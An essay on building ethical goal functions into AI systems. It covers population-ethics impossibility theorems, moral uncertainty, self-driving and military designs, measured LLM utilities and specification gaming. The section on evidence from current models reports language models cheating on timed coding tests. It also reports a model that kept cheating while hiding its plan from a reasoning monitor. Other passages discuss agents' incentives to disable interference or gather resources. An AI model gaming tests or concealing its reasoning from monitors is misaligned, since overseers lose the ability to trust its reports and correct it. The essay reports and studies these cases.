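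The philosopher Derek Parfit used the name "Repugnant Conclusion" for the claim that, for any population of very happy people, some larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. Arrhenius points out in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* that this is a problem for anyone who thinks welfare matters when everything else is equal, not only for utilitarians.

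Averaging avoids this conclusion but leads to one that is arguably worse. Adding 10 billion people at 80 to a population of 10 billion at 100 lowers the average to 90. Adding 100 million people in torment, at −100, instead lowers it only to 98. A goal function based on the average therefore ranks adding the tormented people above adding the people at 80.

Mixing the total and the average fails once a population is large enough. Suppose the score is the average plus a hundredth of the total in billions. The happy population scores 110 and the huge one 101, which seems right. But if the huge population grows tenfold, it scores 1,001. Eckersley notes that any exchange rate between a total and an average has this problem, because the total can grow without limit and eventually outweighs the average.

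### Four conditions that conflict

Arrhenius proved that the trouble doesn't come from a poor choice of formula. The simplest of his theorems that Eckersley presents has four conditions, each of which seems hard to deny:

- Quality: there is at least one population of equally and extremely happy people that is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are all barely worth living.
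- Dominance Addition: making everyone who already exists better off, and adding people with lives worth living, does not make things worse.
- Inequality Aversion: take any high, middle and low level of welfare, and any group at the high level. There is some larger group at the low level such that putting everybody in both groups at the middle level would be at least as good.
- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.

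Now compare four populations, where A is one that satisfies the Quality condition.

| Population | Members | Total welfare (billions) | Average | Best-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion at 101, 990 billion at 1 | 2,000 | 2 | 101 |
| B | 1,000 billion at 2 | 2,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1,000 billion at 3 | 3,000 | 3 | 3 |

By Dominance Addition, A+ is no worse than A. By Inequality Aversion, B is at least as good as A+, provided that 990 billion extra people are enough. (If they aren't, the condition guarantees that some larger number is.) By Egalitarian Dominance, Z is better than B. So Z is better than A, but Quality requires A to be at least as good as Z.

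To meet all the conditions, a machine that gives every population a number would have to score A+ at least as high as A, B at least as high as A+, Z higher than B, and A at least as high as Z. No four numbers can do that, so the designer has to choose which condition to break. Adding up welfare breaks Quality. Averaging it breaks Dominance Addition, because the average falls from 100 to 2 even though everyone in A has gained. Scoring a population by its best-off member breaks Inequality Aversion.

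Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and give up Quality, which is one of eight responses listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*. But Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved a further theorem that replaces Quality with a much weaker condition. Giving up this condition too means accepting a harsher conclusion. A total function accepts it, because ten billion people in agony at −100 and 3,000 billion people at 1 have a total welfare of 2,000 billion, which ranks them above A. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into a powerful machine while people disagree so deeply about which condition to drop.

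### Which systems the theorem affects

Arrhenius's theorems have little bearing on the car at the kerb, where the decision affects who gets hurt but not how many people will ever exist. Eckersley thinks self-driving cars have received too much attention in this debate. His examples are autonomous weapons, software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and systems that allocate money and doctors' time, which trade off length of life, quality of life and fertility. He argues that the theorems also apply to measures already in use, such as the quality-adjusted life year that Britain's National Health Service uses to compare treatments.

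He also expects similar conflicts between other values, such as freedom and knowledge. Researchers have already proved one for fairness, which Goodman (2021) discusses in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose 60 per cent of the women and 40 per cent of the men applying for a job would do it well, and nothing else in the applications helps predict who would. An accurate program gives every woman a score of 60 and every man 40, so a capable man scores lower than an equally capable woman. Giving everybody 50 removes that difference but makes the scores wrong for both groups. A program cannot be accurate for each group and also treat equally capable people alike unless the groups have the same success rate or the program can predict perfectly.

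The objection applies to RLHF as much as to an explicit goal function. A reward model learned from people also gives each outcome a single number, so its ranking must break one of the conditions too.

### Leaving some pairs unranked

Eckersley's first remedy is a partial order, which lets the system treat one outcome as neither better than, worse than, nor equal to another. One way to build it, described in *Repugnance and replacement*, is to take several complete rankings and keep only the comparisons on which they all agree. If we rank by the total and the average from the table, Z beats B on both, and B ties with A+ on both. But A has the lowest total and the highest average, so it remains unranked against the other three.

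Eckersley proved that breaking the circle requires leaving at least two of its comparisons open. If the system leaves only A and A+ unranked, for example, the other conditions still make A at least as good as Z, Z better than B, and B at least as good as A+, so A is better than A+.

Leaving A and Z unranked doesn't satisfy the conditions, because Quality requires A to be at least as good as Z. Arrhenius's 2011 theorem covers incomplete rankings as well as complete ones. A partial order can still stop the machine from acting confidently against a principle, because the machine pauses where the principles conflict.

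A machine that cannot rank two options still needs a way to proceed. Eckersley lists several: do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for an alternative that is clearly better, treat the two as equally good, or do research that might settle the matter. He considers none of them ideal. A hospital's planning system usually has time to consult a committee, but a self-driving car does not. Doing nothing also has consequences if patients are waiting for treatment.

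A planning system that treats unranked options as equal could leave everyone worse off than under its original plan. Let Z− be the same as Z except that everyone scores 2.9 instead of 3. Z is clearly better than Z−, but A is unranked against both. The system could therefore switch from Z to A and later from A to Z−. To prevent this, it has to keep a record of the plans it has abandoned and reject any plan worse than one of them.

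### Probabilities instead of gaps

Eckersley's second remedy is to have the system assign probabilities to several complete rankings. It might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another and 30 per cent sure of the opposite. He proved that this remedy also requires a minimum amount of doubt. If the conditions form a circle of n steps, the system must give at least one of them a probability of 1/n or more of being violated.

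Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one must be 25 per cent or higher. Hardly anybody would doubt Egalitarian Dominance, which favours a population where everyone is better off. If the system treats it as certain, one of the other three must have at least a one-in-three chance of being broken.

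If the doubt is spread evenly, each of the four comparisons is 75 per cent likely to be right. A system that always moved to the population more likely to be better would go from A to A+, then to B, then to Z and back to A. Eckersley instead suggests that the system choose the action most likely to be the best of all if it leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise ask for supervision. Here all four populations are equally likely to be the best, so the system would ask.

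He also hopes that uncertainty will make powerful AI less dangerous. An agent that is certain of its goal has a reason to disable anyone who might interfere. He conjectures that an uncertain agent would disempower others only if they threatened a wide range of objectives, but he offers no proof, and the exception may be large. Money and computing power are useful for almost any objective, so even an uncertain agent has a reason to want them, and anyone competing for them threatens a wide range of objectives.

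### A ranking that depends on where people start

Aliman and Kester accept that Arrhenius's theorems are sound but deny that they count against ethical goal functions. They argue that the theorems apply to functions that score outcomes in a detached way, not to functions that include the mental states of the people doing the scoring. In their example, described earlier, people in a small, well-off population and people in a huge, poor one each reject a move to the other.

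The two judgements are consistent because they concern different transitions. If the function scores whole histories, as Hibbard suggests, it can give a low score to a history in which a small population grows huge and a high score to one in which a huge population stays huge.

But Arrhenius's theorem is about which population is better, and Aliman and Kester no longer have an answer. In their account, whichever population people start in, small or huge, is better for them. This gives up the single ranking that the theorem was about and doesn't show that such a ranking can meet the conditions.

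The difficulty also returns when everyone has the same starting point. For example, an AI system planning the settlement of an empty planet might have four possible plans, which would produce A, A+, B and Z. Nobody dies under any of them. The perceivers are people alive today, and the function scores each plan based on their judgements. These four scores are again numbers, so they cannot meet all four conditions. If the perceivers believe in all four conditions, no function can fit all their intuitions, however much information about their feelings it includes.

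Designers can choose which condition to break by asking perceivers which violation they mind least. That may be the fairest way to choose, but it is a version of a response Eckersley had already considered, which is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions.

Starting points also change over time. People in A might approve a move to A+, since all of them gain and the newcomers have lives worth living. Once A+ exists, 99 per cent of its members gain from a move to B, and everyone in B gains from a move to Z. People in Z refuse to go back, because nearly all of them would have to disappear. Most people approved each of the three steps at the time, but the society ends up with a population that the people in A would have rejected if offered it directly.

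The people in A could avoid this by judging the whole sequence in advance, but they would then have to restrain their successors. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) shows how wasteful such a conflict can be, using an example in which two agents choose one after the other. The first can create a person with welfare 0, who will be gone before the second agent chooses, or a person with welfare −1, who will live later. The second agent then creates either three people at 5 or one person at 6. Each agent wants the highest average welfare among people living from the time of that agent's choice onwards.

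| First agent creates | Second agent creates | Average as the first agent sees it | Average as the second agent sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at 0 | Three at 5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| One person at 0 | One at 6 | 3 | 6 |
| One person at −1 | Three at 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| One person at −1 | One at 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first agent would most prefer to create the person at 0 and have three people at 5 follow. But the second agent, who ignores the person at 0, would then create one person at 6, for an average of 3. If the first agent instead creates the person at −1, the second has to count that person and prefers to create three people at 5. The first agent therefore creates a life not worth living only to influence the second agent's decision.

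Aliman and Kester's functions also let later perceivers judge by a different standard from earlier ones, although they aren't averages of this kind. Democracies tolerate similar reversals from one election to the next. A society may reasonably accept some inconsistency so that it can change its mind, but it should not expect a series of updated functions to form one coherent plan.

### Who should deal with moral uncertainty

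In their 2022 chapter, Aliman and Kester discuss Eckersley's remedy alongside their own. They object to giving a machine probabilities for different moral views and leaving it to resolve the uncertainty after deployment.

One of their arguments comes from Popper's view of knowledge. Since even the best-tested theory may be false, a rational person may act against it to test it. A machine with the same freedom could act against the probabilities people gave it, which would defeat the purpose of controlling it. But designers don't have to grant that freedom. They can use the probabilities as instructions without claiming that the machine reasons about ethics as a person would.

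They also argue that people facing a dilemma can invent a new option, whereas AI in 2022 could only select from the options it had. This argument is much weaker now that AI systems regularly find solutions nobody suggested to them. A system that looks for a better option before choosing between two bad ones would follow Eckersley's recommendation.

Aliman and Kester's best argument is about responsibility. If a hospital's system settles a moral doubt by a random draw, the patient who loses has nobody to hold to account, and the public had no part in the decision. They would leave any random draw to people. They allow partial orders as long as the machine consults a person when it meets an unranked pair of options, so they and Eckersley largely agree when there is time to ask.

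Often there is too little time, or there are too many cases, for people to resolve their moral doubts. A machine that uses one fixed set of weights will then act as though the people who chose them had no doubts, which can be reckless. Suppose a society is 60 per cent confident in a moral view on which a policy is slightly good, worth +1, and 40 per cent confident in a view on which it is a catastrophe, worth −100. A machine that followed the more probable view would adopt the policy. A machine that weighed both views would reject it, because its expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4. Dale and Saad favour a "moral parliament" for similar reasons. But the calculation assumes that both views measure value on the same scale, and comparing value across moral theories raises much the same difficulty as comparing welfare across people.

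A system can easily fail to represent its moral uncertainty, as a recent example shows. In *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models*, Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar (2026) score actions by a weighted sum of their consequences, the intention behind them, and the principles they uphold or violate. A score near zero means that the action is "morally grey". They suggest weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a user who cares mostly about consequences, and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 for one who follows a common approach to medical ethics. If an action rates 0.5 for consequences, −0.5 for intention and 0 for principles, the first set of weights gives 0.35 and the second gives −0.15.

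They also add a penalty that makes the model focus on avoiding the morally worst cases, which is a cautious way to handle doubt. But when Aijaz and colleagues prepared data on 770 university applicants, they labelled each one accepted or rejected depending on whether the applicant's score reached a threshold. The grey area affected where they set the threshold, but they didn't refer uncertain cases to a person.

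### Hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in some cases there is no right ranking to find, even for someone who knows everything relevant. She calls these cases hard choices, and Goodman applies her account to AI.

Chang gives the example of choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone. You have tried both, and neither tastes better. If they were exactly equal, adding whipped cream to the pie should make it better than the sorbet, since pie with cream is better than pie without. Yet you may still be undecided. In that case, neither dessert is better, but they aren't equal either. Chang calls them "on a par", meaning that you can compare them, but not on a single scale.

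A utility function cannot represent two options, such as a pie and a sorbet, as incomparable. It has to give the pie a number that is higher than, lower than or equal to the sorbet's, and if the numbers are equal, any improvement to the pie makes its number higher. Parfit used a related idea against the Repugnant Conclusion. One argument for that conclusion starts with a very happy population and repeatedly replaces it with a larger one whose members are slightly less happy. If every step is an improvement, the huge, badly off population at the end must be better than the first.

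Parfit replied that each pair is only "imprecisely" equal, as Bach and Einstein might be in their achievements. Imprecise equality doesn't carry over from one step to the next, so the last population can still be worse than the first. Arrhenius grants that this reply may block the argument if each step loses some of the best things in life. He is less sure that the reply works if people keep those things but suffer more, and he thinks other routes to the Repugnant Conclusion are harder to block.

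Surveys are unlikely to reveal parity. If the whipped cream adds 0.1 to the pie's utility in a logit model, the predicted share choosing pie rises only from 50 to about 52 per cent. A researcher would see the same result, and estimate nearly equal utilities, if the desserts were on a par and people were picking more or less arbitrarily.

According to Chang, a person resolves a hard choice by committing to one option, and the commitment creates a new reason. Goodman concludes that a machine cannot and should not make such choices for us. In hiring, for example, several definitions of fairness may be on a par, so people have to commit to one.

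This argument counts more against learning values from behaviour than against writing them down. If people partly form their values when they choose, they had no complete reward function beforehand for a program to recover. The same doubt applies to weights estimated from a survey, if anyone treats them as a measurement of what society already valued. But Goodman accepts that a machine can carry out a definition of fairness once people have committed to it. A legislature makes such a commitment when it debates and enacts a goal function. It would still be committing itself in advance to decisions it has never considered, so it should leave room for people to decide the cases that turn out to be hard.

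### What a weighted sum cannot select

In 2018, the computer scientist Peter Vamplew and his colleagues argued that designers should keep an AI system's objectives separate instead of merging them into one reward. The system would then have a list of scores for each option and a rule for choosing between the lists. For example, the rule could require an acceptable level of safety before the system compares options on speed.

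One of their reasons is mathematical. Suppose a city must choose how automated cars drive through a narrow street, and scores three driving styles on how well they protect cyclists and pedestrians.

| Driving style | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Sum with equal weights | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep far from cyclists | 10 | 0 | 5 | 3.16 |
| Keep far from pedestrians | 0 | 10 | 5 | 3.16 |
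| Keep to the middle | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Many people would choose the middle option because it abandons neither group, but no weighted sum of these scores will select it. With a weight of w for cyclists and 1 − w for pedestrians, the middle option always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. A rule requiring at least 3 for each group would select the middle option.

This is a good argument against a plain weighted sum, but other kinds of function can also produce a single number. The last column of the table adds the square roots of the scores, so each further gain in protection counts for less, and the middle option wins. Aliman and Kester allow for such curves in their preference functions. More generally, if a rule ranks a finite list of options completely and consistently, some assignment of numbers will give the same ranking. Keeping the objectives separate still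 helps in practice, because people can see what each option sacrifices and can change the rule without re-estimating every score.

The weighted sum has some merit even here. If cars alternated daily between the two extreme styles, cyclists and pedestrians would each get an average of 5, which is more than the 4 they get from the middle style. If the scores measure small risks that everyone bears many times, alternating is better for both groups. But on any given day it leaves one group with no protection, which is a reason to prefer the middle style. A function that scores only average protection does not capture this, so a society that cares about it has to include it among the attributes.

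## Building the function into a system that acts

Once a society has settled on a function, engineers still have to build a machine that acts on it. Besides the function, a self-driving car needs to detect what is around it, generate possible manoeuvres and predict the outcome of each.

Gros and the TNO researchers want engineers to keep these abilities separate from the goal function, a principle they call orthogonality-based disentanglement. Developers would be responsible for the accuracy of the car's perception and predictions, and legislators for the values in its goal function. After a crash, investigators could then ask whether the car's assessment of the situation was wrong, or whether it was correct but the goal function used weights that the public now regrets.

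### One decision from sensors to action

Suppose the cyclist falls a few metres ahead of the car. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

1. Neural networks process the camera images, radar signals and laser measurements. They find a person lying in the road. They also find a shape on the pavement, in the shadow of a parked van, that has a 10 per cent chance of being a pedestrian.
2. The car adds both to its world model, a running description of where everything is, how it is moving and which traffic rules apply.
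3. A planner proposes manoeuvres that are physically possible: braking in the lane, mounting the kerb or crossing into the oncoming lane.
4. A filter removes whatever the law forbids outright. A lorry is approaching, and the law never allows a car to drive at oncoming traffic, so the third manoeuvre drops out.
5. The car predicts the results. Braking has a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring the cyclist. Mounting the kerb spares the cyclist but has a 50 per cent chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian if one is there, which makes the risk 5 per cent overall.
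6. The goal function gives a serious injury −100 and mounting the kerb −5. Braking therefore scores −30 and mounting the kerb −10.
7. The car starts to steer towards the kerb, and the cycle begins again a fraction of a second later with new data.

If the next image shows that the shape is certainly a pedestrian, the score for mounting the kerb drops to −55 and the car brakes instead. The two manoeuvres score equally when the chance of a pedestrian is 50 per cent.

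Legal rules enter this process either as absolute limits, like the ban on driving at oncoming traffic, or as costs that other considerations can outweigh, like the rule against mounting the kerb. Legislators have to decide which kind each rule is. If they made the kerb rule an absolute limit, the car could never mount the kerb to save a life, which British law allows.

The separation between values and abilities isn't complete. The function can only rank the manoeuvres that the planner proposes, so an engineer who leaves one out makes a decision that legislators don't see. Errors in perception can also undo equal treatment. Suppose two pedestrians stand in the same poor light, and the network gives the one with lighter skin a 60 per cent chance of being a person and the one with darker skin 40 per cent. The car would brake for the first and drive at the second, although the function gives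 their injuries the same weight. Inspecting the function's weights wouldn't reveal this, so regulators would have to test the whole car.

### Hybrid systems and end-to-end networks

Gros calls this design hybrid AI because neural networks handle perception while an explicit, or "symbolic", layer handles planning and goals. The alternative is an end-to-end system, in which a neural network learns to turn camera images directly into driving commands.

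The main example in the case against end-to-end driving is GAIA-1, a model with over 9 billion parameters that the British company Wayve trained on 4,700 hours of driving in London. It is an odd choice because GAIA-1 generates video of what might happen next on a road. It is a predictor rather than a complete driving system, and a hybrid car also needs a predictor.

One of the arguments for hybrids has become weaker. Reed and colleagues argued in 2021 that no set of training examples could cover the rare events in which crashes happen, and Gros argued in 2024 that deep learning copes poorly with situations unlike its training examples. Crashes are still rare in driving data, but systems built on neural networks now regularly solve problems that differ greatly from anything in their training. Car makers have also moved towards learned driving. Tesla, for example, replaced most of its hand-written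 driving code with an end-to-end network in 2024.

The argument about control has held up better. An end-to-end network contains no number that a legislature could change to adjust the kerb rule, and engineers can't simply delete a bad example from a network that has already learned from it. A hybrid car can also record the scores −30 and −10 for a court to read. A neural network can be trained to explain its decisions in words, but the explanation may not match the actual cause.

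Experts have to write a symbolic system's rules and knowledge by hand, which is slow, expensive and prone to error. But a goal function needs only several options to choose from, predictions stated in terms of its attributes, and a final choice that follows the scores. A learned driving system could supply the options and predictions, as long as it proposed several paths instead of one. The case for hybrid systems in 2026 is therefore only for keeping the final choice explicit, which is much less than Gros asked for.

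### Why not write better traffic rules?

Reed and colleagues explain why traffic law is not enough to control what cars do, using speeding and mounting the kerb as examples. The law relies on human discretion. Drivers must judge when even the speed limit is too fast for the weather, and they may pass a red light to make way for an ambulance. The police overlook many small breaches and never see most of the others. An automated car records its own speed continuously, so the authorities would have to decide whether to prosecute every breach.

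A different problem with a separate rulebook for machines is that its exceptions would need exceptions of their own, as the replies to the Law Commission illustrate. Some respondents would never let an automated car speed. They feared that any tolerance would become the real limit, and argued that a driver shouldn't begin a manoeuvre that needs extra speed. Others would allow speeding to finish overtaking before meeting oncoming traffic, or to avoid braking sharply where the limit drops. Some suggested a maximum of 5 or 10 seconds. But the five seconds could run out while the car was still beside a lorry, facing oncoming traffic.

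The proposed rules for mounting kerbs have the same weakness. They depend on the car being able to tell whether the pavement is clear, on the car moving slowly, and on whether a human driver would have been justified in mounting the kerb. The car still has to judge whether these conditions hold.

Under a goal function, the car would calculate which speed gives the best result. Suppose it is overtaking a lorry at the speed limit when another car appears ahead, and that a collision scores −10,000 and brief speeding −2.

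| Option | Chance of a collision | Cost of speeding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the limit | 1 in 1,000 | 0 | −10 |
| Brake and drop back | 1 in 2,000 | 0 | −5 |
| Speed up briefly | 1 in 10,000 | −2 | −3 |

The car speeds up. On an empty road, where speeding would not prevent a collision, it would keep to the limit unless the function assigned a value above 2 to the few seconds saved. So whether the tolerance becomes the real limit depends on the size of the penalty, which the legislature sets.

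The objection that a driver shouldn't begin such a manoeuvre is harder to answer. A car that can speed up to escape danger will predict that overtaking is safer, so it will overtake more often. Designers would have to look for this effect in simulations. The function also has to account for predictability. Reed and colleagues cite a study by Noah Goodall in which automated vehicles were rear-ended 4.8 times as often as human-driven ones, probably in part because of where the automated cars stopped.

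Reed and colleagues see a serious problem with using the function only in emergencies, because someone would have to define an emergency in advance. A version of this problem arose in the later driving study, which used separate weights for critical and non-critical situations.

### The military version

Elands, Huizing and colleagues propose a similar design for military systems, with two functions. The legislature writes an ethical goal function that includes the laws of war. The commander writes a mission goal function that must comply with that function and with the rules of engagement. The system calculates and explains the best course of action, which the commander approves or vetoes. Courts can later examine both functions to decide who was responsible for an unlawful act.

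This gives a clearer chain of responsibility than code written by a manufacturer, but two details weaken it. A commander without an ethical function may write the ethical part under time pressure, and the legislature reviews it afterwards. Anyone who overrides the machine may also have to justify doing so to the judicial authorities, which gives a nervous commander a reason to approve. Elands and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have to validate the framework.

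### Can a language model be given a goal function?

The large language models behind chatbots increasingly act as agents, and they have no goal function that anyone can read or edit directly. But researchers can measure the trade-offs a model makes and try to change them through training.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did both. They took 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty, and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. The models could answer only "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome a utility μ and a variance σ², choosing the values that best fitted the answers:

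P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's mean utility is 1 higher than the other outcome's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. The formula works much like the logit, except that it allows answers to be more erratic for some outcomes than for others.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities also implied exchange rates that no developer would have chosen. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives.

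Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace the utilities of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with those of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a large language model played six citizens, with ages, jobs and incomes drawn from US census data, and each citizen cast a vote. The researchers trained Llama to reproduce the split of votes on 10,196 questions. On 2,550 other questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent.

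This shows that training can move a model's stated preferences towards a chosen target. It is weaker evidence that the result would represent a society. No real citizens took part, and the simulated ones voted without deliberating, although deliberation is the purpose of such an assembly. The researchers also assigned each citizen to one of the two main parties at random, regardless of age, job or state. All the questions came from the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so most of the test used new pairings of familiar outcomes. Agreement on new outcomes could be lower, although the model's answers to political questions also became less one-sided.

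Critics have since questioned what the measured utilities mean. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries but added a neutral option, and GPT-4o chose it every time. When the researchers removed that option, a ranking of countries reappeared. The ranking may reflect a slight preference that appears only when the model has to choose. Such a preference would still matter if a machine had to choose, but it would be weak evidence that the model values one life ten times as much as another.

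The numbers also depend on the task. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to make such choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but the exchange rates did. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to derive an ethical goal function from a language model, because the function depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not only on their ranking.

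Even stable utilities may not govern what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities that predicted 94.4 per cent of seven models' held-out choices. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was on offer preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better work in 76.8 per cent of comparisons. Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, and a model could still follow its utilities when choosing between plans. But changing a model's answers to a questionnaire may not change how it acts.

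A safer design keeps the function outside the model. The language model proposes plans and predicts their results, while a short separate program applies the public weights. The model still has to describe each plan in terms of the attributes, but the engineers shouldn't let it supply the weights too. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested models that estimate what a person would pay for things. A model might value a mug at £10 and a pen at £4, for example, but value swapping the pen for the mug at £3 instead of £6. No single utility function fits such answers. Smaller models can fail in simpler ways. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always picked whichever option came first.

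### What happens to whatever the function leaves out

A machine that searches hard for the highest score will sacrifice anything the score omits if doing so raises the score even slightly. Perverse instantiation is the extreme case, but the same thing can happen gradually with a function that looks sensible.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied a simple model in which people care about several attributes of the world and always want more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The machine's function includes only some of these attributes. They proved that if the machine settles at the highest score it can reach, every omitted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly without lowering its score, then use the freed resources to raise an included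 attribute. That would raise the score, so the original score couldn't have been the highest.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. People care about four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The function includes only revenue and engagement. The starting values below are invented.

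| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, the true value rises with the score, as the system's designers hoped. But the last step adds only 0.14 to the score and takes 1.86 off the true value. Someone who tested the system only up to the middle stage would have approved it.

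Nothing in this table can fall below zero, which limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an omitted attribute can fall far enough and raising any attribute further eventually stops being worth the resources it takes. The driving study's six attributes have a mild version of this fault because they leave out arrival time.

How much this matters depends on how many plans the machine compares. Suppose the function gives one plan in every 10,000 a score that is far too high. A car that compares 20 manoeuvres has about a 0.2 per cent chance of encountering such a plan. A system that searches through a million plans will find about 100, and it will probably choose one of them because of their inflated scores. A function that works well in a car could therefore fail in a more capable planner, even with the same weights.

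### Evidence from current models

Language models already exploit gaps in the objectives that developers train and test them on. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* describes one test for this. A model has to speed up a program, which is timed by a script the model can't edit. The model could cheat, for example, by recognising the test data and returning stored answers. Another model then checks how often it cheats.

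Penalising a model for what it writes about cheating can make the cheating harder to detect. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model on coding tasks while a second model checked its written reasoning. The first model lost reward whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. After enough of this training, it still cheated, but its reasoning often no longer revealed the plan.

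Applying a goal function with fixed weights doesn't train the car, so the car has no opportunity to learn this kind of concealment. The risk returns if developers use the function's score to train the planner. For example, if the function based its legality score on the planner's description of each manoeuvre, training would favour descriptions that left out the kerb. Developers should therefore measure each attribute with something that training can't change.

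### Inputs made to mislead

The function also goes wrong if someone feeds it false information. Gros warns that deep learning is vulnerable to attackers who alter road signs or markings in ways that people don't notice but that make a neural network misread them. A hybrid car is also vulnerable, since it uses the same kind of network for vision.

A prankster could stand a cardboard figure on the pavement. If that raised the estimated chance of a pedestrian from 10 to 60 per cent, the score for mounting the kerb would fall from −10 to −35. The car would then brake, which scores −30, and perhaps hit the cyclist. This would happen even if every weight in the function were perfect. Comparing camera images with laser measurements helps against a painted figure but not against a solid one.

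Publishing the weights makes this kind of attack easier to plan, because anyone can work out that the threshold is 50 per cent. Keeping them secret would be a poor solution, because it would stop courts and citizens from checking the function, and an attacker could still learn a good deal by watching how cars behave. Protecting the function from tampering is simpler. Reed and colleagues want updates to be secure and car owners to be unable to alter the weights. Elands and colleagues add that the system must never be able to change its own function.

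### Limits, narrow tasks and human approval

Designers can reduce these dangers without finding a perfect function. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if a machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any rise in its score is a real improvement. But this can make the machine useless. In the table, the starting values already use all the resources, so a system that had to keep diversity and well-being at 7 couldn't improve anything. Designers would also struggle to protect attributes nobody has listed.

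Their other remedy is for people to change the function as the machine works. In the example, people would begin with revenue and engagement, which are scarce, and stop when all four attributes reach 5, where the true value is highest. The guarantee holds only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. People must also notice that diversity is falling, even though the function doesn't measure it.

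A narrow task makes both remedies more realistic. A car can only steer, brake and accelerate, and a legislature can restrict it to certain roads and speeds. Such a machine has few ways to raise its score, and engineers can simulate many of them. An agent that can write software, spend money and send messages has far more, and no committee could list everything those actions might affect. This is a reason to start with cars, and to doubt that success with them shows a goal function would be safe in a general-purpose agent.

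In unusual cases, the system can ask a person before acting, if there is time. A car can wait for a remote operator's approval before mounting the kerb at walking pace to clear a traffic jam, but not before reacting to a cyclist falling in front of it. The system also has to recognise that a case is unusual, and the function's own attributes won't always reveal this. If a carnival procession is using the pavement and the function has no term for processions, the scores may look ordinary. Designers would need a separate check that compares the whole scene with those people have already approved, and sends the car's plan to a person if it finds no similar scene.

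## Testing, approving and revising the function

A goal function can give sensible answers in every case its designers thought of and still be unfit for public roads. A legislature therefore needs tests that could show the function is wrong, and it should decide what counts as failing before it sees the results.

### What each test can miss

The easiest test is to use the function to predict choices it was not fitted to. Gros and colleagues correctly predicted 63.8 per cent of such choices. They also report about 70 per cent accuracy in a check on whether people grew tired, but that figure probably includes choices the model had already been fitted to.

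This test counts every choice equally, so a wrong prediction about a death lowers the score no more than one about a scratched lamp post. A function that copies people's prejudices will also score well. Aliman and Kester also point out that what people think they ought to do can differ from what they want an AI to do, so the survey questions have to be about what the AI should do.

Gros and colleagues plan a more direct test. They would show people simulated decisions, explain which attributes decided each one and why, and ask whether the decision meets their ethical expectations. People may reject a good decision if they don't know what the car was avoiding, but a fluent explanation can also lead them to approve a bad one. Researchers could check for this by showing another group the opposite decision with an equally good explanation. If explanations raised approval of braking from 60 to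 75 per cent, and approval of swerving in the same scene from 40 to 55, the 15-point rise would not be evidence in favour of braking.

Both tests depend on which cases people see, and the worst answers may be in cases nobody picked. A computer can search for those cases. The driving study's levels allow 1,024 descriptions of a critical outcome, which gives 262,144 pairs in which one option kills somebody and the other causes a severe injury. With the published weights, the car would choose the death in a little over a quarter of these pairs. Many of the combinations would hardly ever arise on a road, so this fraction doesn't predict how often a car would make that choice. But a legislator who wants life to come first could reject the function after seeing a single pair in which the car chooses the death.

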